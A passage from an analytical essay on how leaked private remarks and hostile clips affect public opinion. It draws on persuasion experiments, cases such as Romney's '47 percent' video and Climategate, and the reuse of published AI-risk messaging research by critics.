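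Brock and Becker reported in 1965 that overhearing gave no advantage to messages that argued against the listener's own position. This limit may not protect advocates whose messages leak to hostile audiences, because both experiments were about whether listeners came to agree with a message, and the damage from a leak depends more on whether they think the speaker meant it. A veteran can reject everything in the union talk and still be certain that it shows what the advocate really thinks. The overhearing experiments did not directly test whether listeners take overheard messages as sincere, though the textbook's explanation suggests they would.

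Walster and Festinger's students also had no intermediary to distrust. A veteran who sees a leaked clip knows that somebody chose to post it and may wonder why. The veteran could then distrust how the poster cut the clip, but would have no new reason to doubt that the speaker was candid, since the speaker still didn't know that veterans would hear the remarks.

Secrecy can also make information seem better than it is. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, participants judged government documents to be of higher quality when they were labelled secret. The researchers explained in The New York Times, in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, that their materials were two real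 policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, both of which the government had already released. They also found that people thought a national security decision was wiser if it rested on information labelled secret.

Readers can often reasonably assume that a government knows things the newspapers don't. They wouldn't make the same assumption about an AI safety group's strategy memo, so the finding about quality probably doesn't apply well to it. They might still find the memo more revealing than the group's website, for the same reason that the Stanford students trusted the graduate students in the lounge.

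These findings suggest that if an advocate gives a public talk about children's safety and someone then leaks an email about extinction that the advocate sent to a donor, many readers are likely to take the email as the real view and the talk as a front. They could easily be wrong, because people tailor private messages too. The advocate may have played up extinction because the donor cares about it. A leak could also help an advocate whose private remarks match the public ones. It would be harder to accuse someone of stoking fear for money if a recording showed the same person sounding just as frightened among friends.

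The reason for secrecy also seems to matter. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents generally disliked secret diplomacy. They were more tolerant of it when a government wanted to protect sensitive information or improve the chance of an agreement, and less tolerant when it wanted to avoid criticism at home. By analogy, an advocate could defend a closed briefing on how AI might help someone build a biological weapon much more easily than one closed because conservatives would have hated it. Voters can also penalize candidates they think are pandering, even if the candidates have kept nothing secret.

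### Captions and cuts

The most direct test of a hostile caption comes from Austria. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 people one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Each version contained a clip of 25 seconds or less. The control group saw the original clip with an accurate caption. The clip came from a Vatican News interview in which von der Leyen stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe.

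A second group saw the same clip under a caption claiming that von der Leyen "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome. The other two groups saw that caption too, but with altered footage. One alteration was a "cheapfake", made with ordinary editing tools, which spliced in von der Leyen's own words about Christian refugees from other interviews. The other was a deepfake, in which a voice imitator made the claim and an app changed the lip movements to match. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, with these average results:

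| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Original clip, hostile caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Spliced clip, hostile caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, hostile caption | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The hostile caption alone raised the false belief by 0.23 standard deviations, lowered the rating of von der Leyen's integrity and made the post somewhat less credible, but none of these differences from the control group was statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group and the strict test that Weikmann and colleagues applied, an experiment would miss an effect of 0.23 standard deviations more than half the time. The result is therefore decent evidence that the caption did not have a large effect, but the experiment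 could easily have missed a small one.

Participants did notice the caption. Weikmann and colleagues asked them how far the post had included the claim that only Christian refugees were welcome, and the average answer was 3.60 with the hostile caption and 2.31 with the accurate one. Participants seem to have taken in the claim without adopting it, perhaps because they could watch the clip, which did not support it. An opponent who captioned the union clip "Here is what she tells the unions" would not have this problem, because the caption would be true.

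The spliced clip is the closest of the four to contextomy, because the words about refugees were von der Leyen's own. It raised false belief by 0.44 standard deviations, even though people found the post less credible than the original. The deepfake was by far the least credible version, but it also raised false belief, and it was the only version that significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity. Seeing and hearing someone appear to say something may influence people even when they doubt the recording, though Weikmann and colleagues could not establish the mechanism. They measured the false belief with a single question that resembled the caption, so some participants may have been partly recalling the post.

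If the pattern holds elsewhere, an opponent would gain more by cutting the union talk than by writing an outraged sentence above it. The subject also matters. In an American experiment with 982 participants, video made false claims about the Russian invasion of Ukraine more credible than text or still images did, but the format made no difference for claims about the disappearance of flight MH370.

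Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a video clip does more harm than a screenshot of the same words. In research reported by MIT News in 2021, video was only modestly more persuasive than text. In Dan's experiment, fake videos about sex, corruption or prejudice damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. A possible explanation is that video does little to make an argument more persuasive but has a larger effect on how people judge someone's character. If so, a leaked email would damage an advocate's reputation less than a video of the advocate reading it aloud.

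Editing can change opinions without making a claim that could be fact-checked. *Thirst Traps and Quick Cuts* describes an experiment with "edits", the heavily stylised short videos that TikTok users make from footage of public figures. Edits that made politicians look "badass" improved overall ratings of Donald Trump but not of Joe Biden. The edits were flattering, so the result doesn't prove that mocking edits would lower ratings, but it suggests that the same treatment can work on one speaker and fail on another.

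### How much carries over to AI risk

Most of these participants judged people they had never heard of. That is less of a problem here because most voters probably couldn't name an AI safety advocate either. A hostile clip may well be the first thing a veteran learns about the speaker, which puts the veteran in much the same position as Cohen and colleagues' participants, who read about an invented candidate. Their finding that a refuted accusation still does some damage is the most likely to apply to AI safety advocates. The effect appeared in two large experiments, lasted two days, and did not depend on forgetting or political orientation. It should be weaker for a famous scientist, about whom people have other evidence.

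People would probably also take unguarded remarks about AI to be sincere. Knowing that a speaker had no motive to please them gives them grounds for trust that have little to do with smoking or with 1962. But there is no good estimate of how large the effect would be for a leaked remark about AI, and it might be small among people who distrust the leaker. The extra weight given to secret documents is less likely to apply to AI, since the participants were judging papers from agencies that handle real secrets.

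PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment that followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. The videos damaged reputations even when viewers realised they were fake. Given this finding and the Austrian results, an audience's scepticism alone is unlikely to protect an advocate from a fabricated or heavily spliced clip.

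The effect of competing messages is harder to estimate. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' experiments spent half an hour on questionnaires and other tasks, and by the end the harm from a refuted accusation had fallen by about half. On a busy feed, a single clip might fade at least as fast. But an opponent can post the clip every week for a year, and none of these experiments tested that kind of repetition. Supporters can also reply with their own clips, which might help or might just remind people of the first one.

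The caption result is the hardest to transfer. Weikmann and colleagues chose von der Leyen partly because they expected Austrians not to have strong opinions about her, whereas veterans may have strong opinions about union politics. In the Austrian experiment, people who opposed immigration found the fakes no more credible than others did, but in an exploratory analysis they judged von der Leyen more harshly after seeing the deepfake. A hostile audience might react to the union clip the same way, accepting no new facts from it but liking the speaker less.

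Experimenters also choose viewers at random and make them watch. A real clip mainly reaches the followers of whoever posted it. Many of them scroll past, and many of the rest already disliked the cause and have little trust left to lose. The average harm per viewer is therefore probably smaller than in an experiment. The harm could still matter to an advocate whose bill depends on one senator, if that senator's staff watched the clip.

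## Leaked remarks in political campaigns and public controversies

In an election campaign, opponents can repeat a damaging clip for weeks, and pollsters are already measuring opinion when it appears. Campaigns are therefore a useful check on experiments in which people watch a clip once. The remarks Americans remember best dominated the news for days or weeks, but their effect on voting intentions was mostly small. Where the polls did move, it is hard to say why.

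### Obama and the "bitter" voters

On 6 April 2008 Barack Obama, then competing with Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination, spoke to donors at a private house in San Francisco. He tried to explain why he was struggling with working-class voters in Pennsylvania, which would hold its primary on 22 April. He said that people in towns that had lost their jobs were bitter, and that it was no surprise they "cling to guns or religion" or to hostility towards outsiders.

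Mayhill Fowler, who made the remark public, was an Obama supporter who had donated to his campaign and wrote about it for OffTheBus, a citizen journalism project. She told the journalist Jordan Michael Smith that she had almost left her tape recorder at home because, in her experience, nothing newsworthy ever happened at fundraisers. Her husband thought the remark was unimportant. She hesitated for days, then published on 11 April, choosing a Friday in the hope that the story would get less attention. The post had about 5,000 views by half past two and 89,000 two hours later. The project's co-founder recalled in HuffPost that the story had reached the television programme *Meet the Press* within two days.

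Fowler thought her article was complimentary, but she complained that a candidate who promised to end division shouldn't describe one group of people to another in purely negative terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposing Mayhill Fowler, citizen journalist, who scoops the pros* (2008) made the point more crudely, joking about politicians who say one thing in San Francisco and another in a Pennsylvania bowling alley. Clinton used the candidate's remark in her speeches and a commercial, according to Gallup.

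Obama's poll numbers barely changed after the remark became public. Gallup's *Obama Support Among "Bitter" Voters Unchanged* compared 1,210 Democratic voters interviewed just before the story broke with 1,314 interviewed just after. Obama's support fell by three points among those earning $24,000 or less, which could easily have been chance, and by one point among those who had not gone beyond high school. His lead among Democrats who worried about money went from 15 points to 14. In Pennsylvania, a Quinnipiac poll reported by CBS News showed Clinton ahead 50% to 44% both before and after. Salon (2008) cited another poll in which a strong majority of Pennsylvanians said the remark hadn't offended them.

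These surveys covered only the first few days, and Gallup warned that a coming debate might bring the remark to more people. Clinton briefly caught up nationally after that debate, but Gallup's *Obama Maintains National Lead* showed Obama ahead by 10 points again on the day of the primary. Clinton won Pennsylvania by about nine points, a somewhat larger margin than in the Quinnipiac poll, so the remark may have hurt Obama slightly there.

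Obama's remark lasted much longer as a slogan. Michigan Public's *Hillary Clinton's 'Basket Of Deplorables,' In Full Context Of This Ugly Campaign* (2016) describes how activists in the Tea Party, the conservative movement that grew after Obama's victory, made it a mantra. Most of them would never have voted for him, but a phrase that helps opponents organise can do damage that a poll of voting intentions would miss.

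### Romney and the "47 percent"

On 17 May 2012, Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney spoke at a dinner in Boca Raton, Florida, where donors had paid $50,000 each. One of them asked how he would persuade people to take care of themselves. Romney answered that 47% of Americans would vote for Obama no matter what, because they depended on the government and believed they were victims, and that his job was "not to worry about those people". Scott Prouty, a bartender at the dinner, recorded him. Prouty later said that people ought to know what Romney was really thinking (WBUR, 2013), which reflects the usual assumption that people say what they really think in private.

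Prouty began trying to distribute the material about two weeks after the dinner, according to Columbia Journalism Review, with almost no success. He had disguised the picture to protect himself, so nobody could verify the clips. In Mother Jones' *The Story Behind the 47 Percent Video* (2012), the reporter David Corn recounts that bloggers occasionally rediscovered one of the clips and that somebody pasted it into a comments section. In August a freelance researcher found it through a YouTube search and put Corn in touch with Prouty. Corn worked out where and when Romney had spoken, and published the recording on 17 September, four months after the dinner. Within a week the "47 percent" clip had 3.4 million views on YouTube.

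Hunt and Peoples (2012) reported in *Romney defends 'off the cuff' remarks caught on secret video* that Obama's campaign seized on the video at once. Romney held a hurried press conference that night, said he had not put the point elegantly, and asked for the full recording. Mother Jones posted it the next day, but it didn't help him because the excerpt had been accurate.

The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck, who wrote a book about the campaign called *The Gamble*, saw much less of an effect from the video than the many commentators who thought the election was over. Sides summarised their evidence in *Romney likely loser, even without famous video* (Salon, 2013). The week after the release was the worst for Romney's news coverage between May and November, but Obama's lead in Gallup's polls barely changed. It was 48% to 45% the week before, 48% to 46% the week after, and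 49% to 45% the week after that. Voters were no more likely than before to think that Romney didn't care about people like them.

YouGov's polls showed more movement. Obama's lead grew from five points to eight in two weeks, entirely because Romney's support fell from 44% to 41%. Most of those who left Romney had supported him when YouGov first interviewed them in December 2011, and they became undecided rather than switching to Obama. Good Authority's *The myth of Mitt Romney's 47% comment won't die* (2023), also by Sides, reports that the share of Republicans who were undecided rose from 4% to nearly 12% in the two weeks after the release. That share dropped to little more than 1% after the first presidential debate on 3 October.

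The video probably shook some of Romney's own supporters for about two weeks. Beyond that, it did little to help Obama's campaign, since the people it offended most already opposed Romney. In a YouGov poll a few days after the release, 39% of respondents called the comments a serious mistake, and 85% of those respondents were Democrats. Among independents, 44% thought the comments were no mistake at all, while 26% thought they were a serious mistake.

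Another reason may be that few people recognised themselves in the remark. Romney had described the 47% as people who pay no income tax, but in a survey reported by Salon's *Study* (2012), 80% of respondents believed that they paid federal income tax, though many were surely wrong. In the same research, a Vanderbilt and YouGov test of the clip, 24% of swing voters said it made them less likely to vote for Romney, according to Vanderbilt University's *Romney not hurt much in aftermath of '47 percent' clip* (2012). But people are poor judges of what changes their votes, and the Gallup figures give no sign that close to a quarter of swing voters turned away from him.

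Elsewhere in the recording, Romney explained that he said milder things about Obama in public because they tested better. Mother Jones' *Romney Tells Millionaire Donors What He REALLY Thinks of Obama Voters* reports that a donor asked why he didn't attack Obama as corrupt. Romney replied that the voters he needed had supported Obama in 2008 and didn't want to hear that they had been wrong. The campaign had learned from focus groups that these voters liked the phrase "over his head".

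Romney also told the donors that he saw little prospect of a Palestinian state alongside Israel, which came close to plainly contradicting his public support for one. Corn wrote a separate article about the remark but had expected it to interest mainly people who follow foreign policy. Both passages reached the same journalists in the same week as the "47 percent" remark, and neither became famous. One recording can't settle the matter, but voters seem to care less about whether a politician adjusts the message than about whether he despises them.

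### How a poll can swing when nobody changes their mind

Even the small shifts in these polls may be partly an illusion. Suppose a state has 10,000 Democrats and 10,000 Republicans, all of whom intend to vote for their own party's candidate. In a normal week, 10% of each group agree to answer a pollster's questions, so the pollster hears from 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans and reports a tie.

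Then a recording embarrasses the Republican candidate. Nobody changes their vote, but Republicans are less willing to discuss politics with a stranger, and only 8% of them answer. The pollster now reaches 1,000 Democrats and 800 Republicans. The poll shows the Democrat leading about 56% to 44%, and the newspapers conclude that the recording has transformed the race.

Pollsters usually correct their samples for age, sex, race and education, which wouldn't solve this problem. If too few young men answer, the pollster gives more weight to those who did, but in this example they too are disproportionately Democrats. To fix it, the pollster would have to know how many Democrats and Republicans the sample should contain.

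*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern around the first debate of 2012, after which most polls showed a surge for Romney. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, Obama led 51% to 42% in September but was tied with Romney at 46% in early October. The share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. This suggests that Pew was reaching different people, since millions of voters are unlikely to have suddenly forgotten how they voted.

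Gelman and colleagues surveyed people who played games on Microsoft's Xbox, 83,283 of whom had answered at least once before the debate. These players were mostly young men, but the researchers knew each player's party, ideology and past vote, and could adjust for who responded each day. Obama's support dropped by six points after the debate when they corrected only for demographics, but by two or three when they also corrected for politics. Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney.

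As after a debate, supporters of the embarrassed side could plausibly stop answering polls after a leak, which would usually make the leak look more damaging than it was. YouGov's finding about wavering Republicans is less vulnerable to this bias, because it compares Republicans with Republicans and the pollster had interviewed them before. The finding could still be exaggerated if the most loyal Republicans were also the most reluctant to respond that fortnight.

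### Clinton's "deplorables" and her paid speeches

Hillary Clinton made her best-known remark of 2016 in front of reporters, so it wasn't a leak. At a New York fundraiser on 9 September, she said that half of Donald Trump's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables" because they were racist, sexist or otherwise bigoted. Associated Press' *Clinton puts many Trump backers in 'basket of deplorables'* (2016) reports an audience of about 1,000 people. According to Michigan Public, the fundraiser was one of only six, out of more than 330, that Clinton's campaign had opened to the press.

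Clinton had already divided Trump's voters into two baskets at closed fundraisers in August, and a guest had described this to Politico. She used the image again the day before the remark that caused the controversy. Neither earlier version attracted much attention, apparently because neither included the word "half". A secret remark can therefore come out without doing harm, and secrecy evidently isn't necessary for a remark to be harmful.

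Trump replied on Twitter the next day. By 12 September his campaign was airing an advertisement, preserved in Museum of the Moving Image's *Deplorables* (2016), in which a narrator tells viewers that Clinton is talking about people like them. The advertisement left out the second basket, which Clinton had described as people the government had let down and who deserved empathy. Clinton said she regretted saying "half" but stood by much of the rest. Trump's supporters put "deplorable" on T-shirts. Romney's 47% remark was not taken up in this way, because hardly anyone wanted to claim to be one of the 47%.

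Clinton's lead shrank over the next two weeks. A national poll by Washington Post-ABC News (2016) ended on 8 September, the day before the remark, and ABC News/Washington Post's *Qualifications, Consistency Help Clinton While Turnout Keeps Trump in the Hunt* (2016) put her ahead by 46% to 41% among likely voters. On 25 September, ABC News/Washington Post's *Clinton-Trump Race Narrows On the Doorstep of the Debates* (2016) reported essentially a dead heat. Quinnipiac University's *Trump Cuts Clinton Lead in Half* (2016) showed her lead falling from 10 points in late August to five in mid-September.

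The remark may not explain all of this change. On 11 September Clinton left a memorial ceremony unwell, stumbled in front of a camera, and then disclosed that she had pneumonia. Her health was in the news for days, and national polls cannot separate its effect from that of the remark. Some of the change may also have come from Trump's supporters being more eager to answer pollsters after the insult.

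The best evidence that Clinton's "deplorables" remark did damage comes from Diane Hessan. The Washington Examiner's *The life and death of Hillary Clinton's deplorables* describes her as a consultant hired by Clinton's team to track undecided voters. NBC Boston reports that Hessan reread her notes after the election and concluded that more of these voters had moved to Trump on the weekend of the remark than at any other moment. Her advantage over most polls was that she followed the same people over time and listened to their reasons. However, her group was limited, and she wrote this when Democrats were looking for an explanation of their defeat.

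In an Associated Press-GfK poll taken after Clinton's "deplorables" remark, 60% of registered voters said that Trump did not respect ordinary Americans, and 48% said so of Clinton. CBS News' *"Deplorables" label has more lasting power for Trump than Clinton* notes that 54% of Democratic voters thought Trump's supporters were worse people than the average American. The remark therefore suited the New York donors it was meant for, since it expressed something that most of Clinton's party believed. On balance it probably lost Clinton some undecided voters, but nobody knows whether it lost her enough to matter in an election that close.

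Clinton's paid speeches are a better example of a leak about tailoring messages to different audiences. In April 2013, when she held no office, she told an apartment-industry audience that people get nervous if they watch politicians bargain, so "you need both a public and a private position". She was talking about how Abraham Lincoln had won votes in Congress to abolish slavery. During the 2016 primaries she refused to release transcripts of such speeches.

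Hillary Clinton's remarks became public on 7 October 2016, nearly three and a half years after she made them, when WikiLeaks began publishing emails that hackers had stolen from her campaign chairman, John Podesta. In one internal email, her staff had collected the passages most likely to cause trouble and put a heading above each. They had headed these remarks with a statement that Clinton believed in having a private and a public position on policy, in effect writing the hostile caption themselves. Any organisation that checks its old talks for embarrassing passages creates a similar document, and would be wise to consider who can read it.

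At a debate two days later, a moderator read out a voter's question about whether it was acceptable for politicians to be "two-faced". Clinton explained that she had been talking about Lincoln, and Trump mocked her for blaming Lincoln. Her explanation was true, but it confirmed her critics' accusation that she thought politicians sometimes need two positions.

The effect of the WikiLeaks release on voters is impossible to isolate because, less than an hour earlier, The Washington Post had released a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women. ABC News/Washington Post's *Enthusiasm for Trump Fades, Yet Partisanship Keeps it Close* (2016) found Clinton ahead by 47% to 43% in mid-October, little changed from 46% to 44% in the previous poll. Clinton's leaked speeches may have lost her votes that she regained because of Trump's recording, or neither may have influenced many voters.

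### Gruber and the health law

Unlike politicians, experts speaking to other experts often don't expect opponents to search through what they say. This makes the case of Jonathan Gruber more relevant to researchers who talk about AI. Gruber, an MIT economist, had advised the Obama administration on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans.

In October 2013 Gruber spoke at an academic conference at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the law's drafters had written it in a tortured way so that budget officials would not count the penalty for going without insurance as a tax. He also said that a lack of transparency had been a huge political advantage, which he attributed to "the stupidity of the American voter". Nobody in the audience seems to have objected. Health economists were used to discussing which features of a law voters notice.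 The university itself put the video online.

The recording of Jonathan Gruber's remark stayed online for thirteen months before it spread in November 2014. Rich Weinstein, an investment adviser from the Philadelphia area who had lost his insurance plan because of the Affordable Care Act, spent his spare time going through recordings of Gruber's talks. Once this one spread, people searched for more and within days found Gruber saying similar things to other audiences, which made it much harder to explain the first remark as a slip. A single clip can thus draw attention to every other recording of the same speaker.

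Opponents of the law called Gruber its architect. Obama replied that Gruber was an adviser who had never worked on the White House staff, which was accurate, but the government had paid Gruber nearly $400,000 for his analysis. In December a House committee summoned Gruber, who apologised. Supporters of a lawsuit against the law's subsidies had already cited a clip from a 2012 talk in which he appeared to say that people in some states would not qualify for them. They presented it as evidence of what the law meant. Gruber said he had misspoken. The Supreme Court upheld the subsidies in 2015.

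There is no good estimate of how far the videos changed opinion about the law. Americans were already deeply divided over it, and the lawsuit and a new enrolment period were in the news at the same time. The kind of harm is clearer. Romney had revealed an attitude, whereas Gruber claimed that the law's drafters had hidden something from the public to get it passed. Listeners who believed him had a reason to distrust earlier arguments for the law, including those made by people who had never met him.

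### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents by climate scientists. Critics searched them for incriminating phrases and found some within days. The most famous came from Phil Jones, the director of the university's Climatic Research Unit, who wrote in an email about using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

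To a colleague, a "trick" could be a clever technique. The "decline" was in temperatures inferred from some tree rings, and those temperatures had stopped matching thermometer readings. To readers who knew neither of these things, Jones seemed to be admitting that the world was cooling and that he had covered it up. His words misled them without being edited, because the scientists' ordinary vocabulary meant something different outside their field.

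Unlike most of the campaign cases, Climategate has a survey that asked people directly about the leak. In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012) questioned 1,001 American adults around the end of December 2009, about a month after the story reached the mainstream news. Only 29% had heard of it, and about 25% had followed it at least a little.

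Of those who had followed the story, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said it had increased their trust. About a quarter of American adults had followed it, so roughly one adult in eight reported losing trust. Among those who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported losing trust, compared with 9% of liberals.

The same researchers had run a similar survey in 2008. Since then, the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source on global warming had dropped nine points, to 74%, and the share who believed global warming was happening had dropped from 71% to 57%. The emails can't explain all of this, because other polls had found belief falling months before their release, and unemployment had soared in the meantime. Leiserowitz and colleagues think the emails deepened a decline that had already begun.

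Asking people whether a story changed their minds also has a weakness. Someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could answer that the emails had reduced their trust, because that was the most critical answer available. Leiserowitz and colleagues did not interview the same people before and after the story broke, so they could not check for this. They concluded that the story mainly affected people already inclined to doubt. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher quoted by Big Think, thought that scientists were overreacting and that a sharp drop in public regard for them was very unlikely.

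These positions can be reconciled. Scientists remained far more trusted than any other source in the survey, and 76% of respondents trusted them in May 2011. But trust fell mainly among conservatives, which matters a good deal to a cause that needs some conservative votes in Congress. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Jones stepped down while an inquiry examined his conduct, received death threats and said that he had considered suicide. Inquiries cleared both him and Michael Mann, the American scientist whose technique the email mentioned. Polls of public trust don't measure the harm to the two men or whether their colleagues became more reluctant to speak.

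### The leaks that nobody remembers

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a misleading sample. People remember a leak because it was colourful, seemed to do damage, or was followed by the speaker's defeat. More than a decade after the 2012 election, a book reviewer was still blaming Romney's loss on the "47 percent" remark, which prompted Sides to write about it again. Hardly anyone blames the "bitter" remark for anything comparable, perhaps because Obama won.

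The chance that any one recording of such remarks becomes a scandal is probably very low, although researchers can't count all the recordings. In the same month as Obama's remark, someone leaked a recording of Clinton complaining to donors about party activists and the progressive group MoveOn. The group's director accused her of getting the facts wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Hillary Clinton dissed party activists and MoveOn.org* (2008) predicted that the recording would cause less fuss than Obama's comment, and it did. Clinton's earlier talk of "baskets" caused no scandal, and neither did most of what Romney said that evening in Boca Raton. Fowler attended many events that she never wrote up.

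The selection problem affects estimates of harm differently. Famous leaks are the ones that looked most damaging, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary leak. Yet even these moved the polls very little. HuffPost (2012) made the same point about that year's other gaffes, again using Sides's figures. If the most notorious remark of a presidential election shifted a few points of support for two weeks, a typical leak presumably shifts almost none. This argument is fairly strong, but it applies only to votes in elections where most people have already picked a side.

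### Candidates and causes

A party's supporters have a reason to forgive its candidate. The Republicans who became undecided after Romney's video still had to choose between Romney and Obama, and one good debate brought them back. A conservative who is put off by an advocate for AI safety does not have to choose between the advocate and the AI companies, and can lose interest in the subject. Losses that were temporary for Romney might therefore be permanent for a cause, although no one has measured this.

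Party loyalty also limits the initial damage from a leaked remark, because most voters support or oppose a candidate whatever they hear. Because opinion about AI risk is less settled, a leak would probably put people off more easily, but fewer of them are already looking for a reason to reject the message.

A cause can change its speakers more easily than a campaign can. Romney's party could not realistically replace him in September, but an AI safety group whose director has offended conservatives can send someone else to speak to them. This works only if the audience accepts that the new speaker is different. Obama tried to distance himself from Gruber, but his opponents kept calling Gruber the law's architect because they benefited from choosing the most embarrassing representative available.

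Having many speakers also creates more opportunities for a leak. Suppose a cause has 50 regular speakers, and each has a 2% chance per year of saying something that turns into a scandal. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one scandal in a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, although each speaker could reasonably feel safe. The 2% is invented, and the real figure may be far lower, but the risk to the cause still grows with every speaker it adds.

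How much a leak harms other members of the speaker's group depends on whether the public can tell them apart from the speaker. Voters knew that the leaked campaign remark was Romney's. The leaked climate emails came from a small number of researchers, but the survey asked about climate scientists in general, and about an eighth of American adults said they now trusted that whole group less.

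## AI risk messages made in the open and reused by opponents

Jonathan Gruber's remark about American voters was on a university's website for thirteen months before an opponent of the health law found it. People who oppose AI safety campaigns can often find material in public sources too. They rarely need hacked files or secret recordings, because campaigners publish their own grant applications, speeches and research on persuasion. Critics can present this material to a new audience as a discovery, although it was already public.

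### A trial, a newsletter and a letter to developers

In late 2025 Sam Nadel, the director of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, asked for $52,747 on Manifund, a website where anyone can read and fund proposals. With 15 days left before the deadline, nobody had pledged any money. The proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), was for a study of why so few of the people who worry about AI do anything about it. Researchers would present possible harms, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and see which made people readier to sign a petition or join a campaign. Nadel promised to publish all the results, brief at least five large donors and advise at least two advocacy organisations. One item in the public list of aims begins "Strategic intelligence for AI safety campaigns", a phrase that opponents could quote unaltered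 against those campaigns.

Social Change Lab ran the trial anyway, with 3,467 British adults, more than twice as many as Nadel had proposed. It registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned participants to read about different harms, and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of those results, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

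AI Panic, a newsletter by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, covered the study in March 2026. The newsletter directory Reletter lists the article as "Study: The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". Weiss-Blatt presented the study as evidence that "doomers" were changing their message after years of unsuccessful warnings about extinction.

Later that month Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, brought the study to a much more technical audience. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) thanked AI Panic for the tip and told developers that an "anti-AI coalition" was surveying the public to find whatever messages would turn people against AI. He warned them to expect many arguments about warfare and the environment.

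Ng was almost certainly describing Social Change Lab's trial, though he named neither the study nor the organisation. He described a large study by a UK group, and Weiss-Blatt gave its title as *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, which is the question in Nadel's application. The date also fits, as do the low ranking for extinction and the high ranking for the environment.

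### What the trial found and what critics made of it

Weiss-Blatt's headline claims more than the trial showed. Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, and Nadel started from the premise that many people are concerned about AI but do nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites several polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The top subject in the index scores exactly 100, so the index seems to rank the harms relative to one another, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

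Ng's account of extinction and the environment is fair. The trial gives less support to his claim that job losses and harm to children motivate people to act. Jobs came well behind the environment. The trial didn't test the effect of AI companions on children, although participants raised child safety themselves when a scandal broke over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. But jobs and children were the two strongest themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, an American study. Ng may have combined the two studies, and since he named neither, his readers couldn't easily check.

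Ng also credited his own community with having "beat it back", meaning the extinction argument. The trial can't support this because it compared subjects at a single moment. Its results can't show whether developers refuted the argument or it never appealed to most people.

Ng's central charge was accurate, though. Social Change Lab did survey the public to learn which arguments would move people, and it intended campaigners to use the answers. But Ng's letter didn't name the organisation, so a reader could easily have pictured a confidential strategy document. In fact this was ordinary published research, and the organisation had described the plan on a public website months earlier. Marwick and boyd observed that names also often disappear when Twitter users pass messages on.

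In the trial, researchers were looking for the best emphasis. It doesn't show any advocate contradicting themselves, and a campaign that used the results would be guilty of concealment only if it hid a motive its supporters would care about. Nobody has measured how the letter affected opinion. Most of the developers who read it were not people Social Change Lab hoped to mobilise, so the direct loss was probably small. The letter may have made them more suspicious of anyone who raises jobs or the environment, including people who have never thought about extinction.

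### The same charge in 2023

Weiss-Blatt had made a similar accusation in 2023, in a two-part series called "The AI Panic Campaign". Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, published in a technology newsletter, summarizes the series, which was about two small groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. They had used surveys to test which descriptions of AI best persuaded people of the danger, and had broken down the answers by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Weiss-Blatt argued that the groups wanted to create a sense of emergency so that governments would restrict AI research.

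The two phrases are a very mild case of tailoring. Campaigners who fear extinction believe that the AI in question would be both superintelligent and dangerous, and neither party would be shocked by the other's leaflet. The list itself was more embarrassing than either phrase, because a voter who would never have objected to the words "dangerous AI" might well object to seeing them in a table with a column for Republicans.

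Ben's Bites warned readers that its summary followed Weiss-Blatt's point of view and that its own biases might have crept in. It also pointed out that lobbyists could be behind exaggerated claims for AI as well as exaggerated fears. So the story reached some new readers with a caution, which Ng's readers didn't get three years later.

### A published test with more to quote

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* would give an opponent much better material than Social Change Lab's trial. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, an agency that became known for its work for Barack Obama. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

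The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the 18 messages at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each message therefore came up about 3.3 times per respondent and roughly 3,500 times in all. A message that people chose as most compelling as often as least compelling would score around zero. The method prevents respondents from rating every message highly, but it measures only relative appeal, because even someone who found all 18 messages convincing would have to pick a least compelling one in each question.

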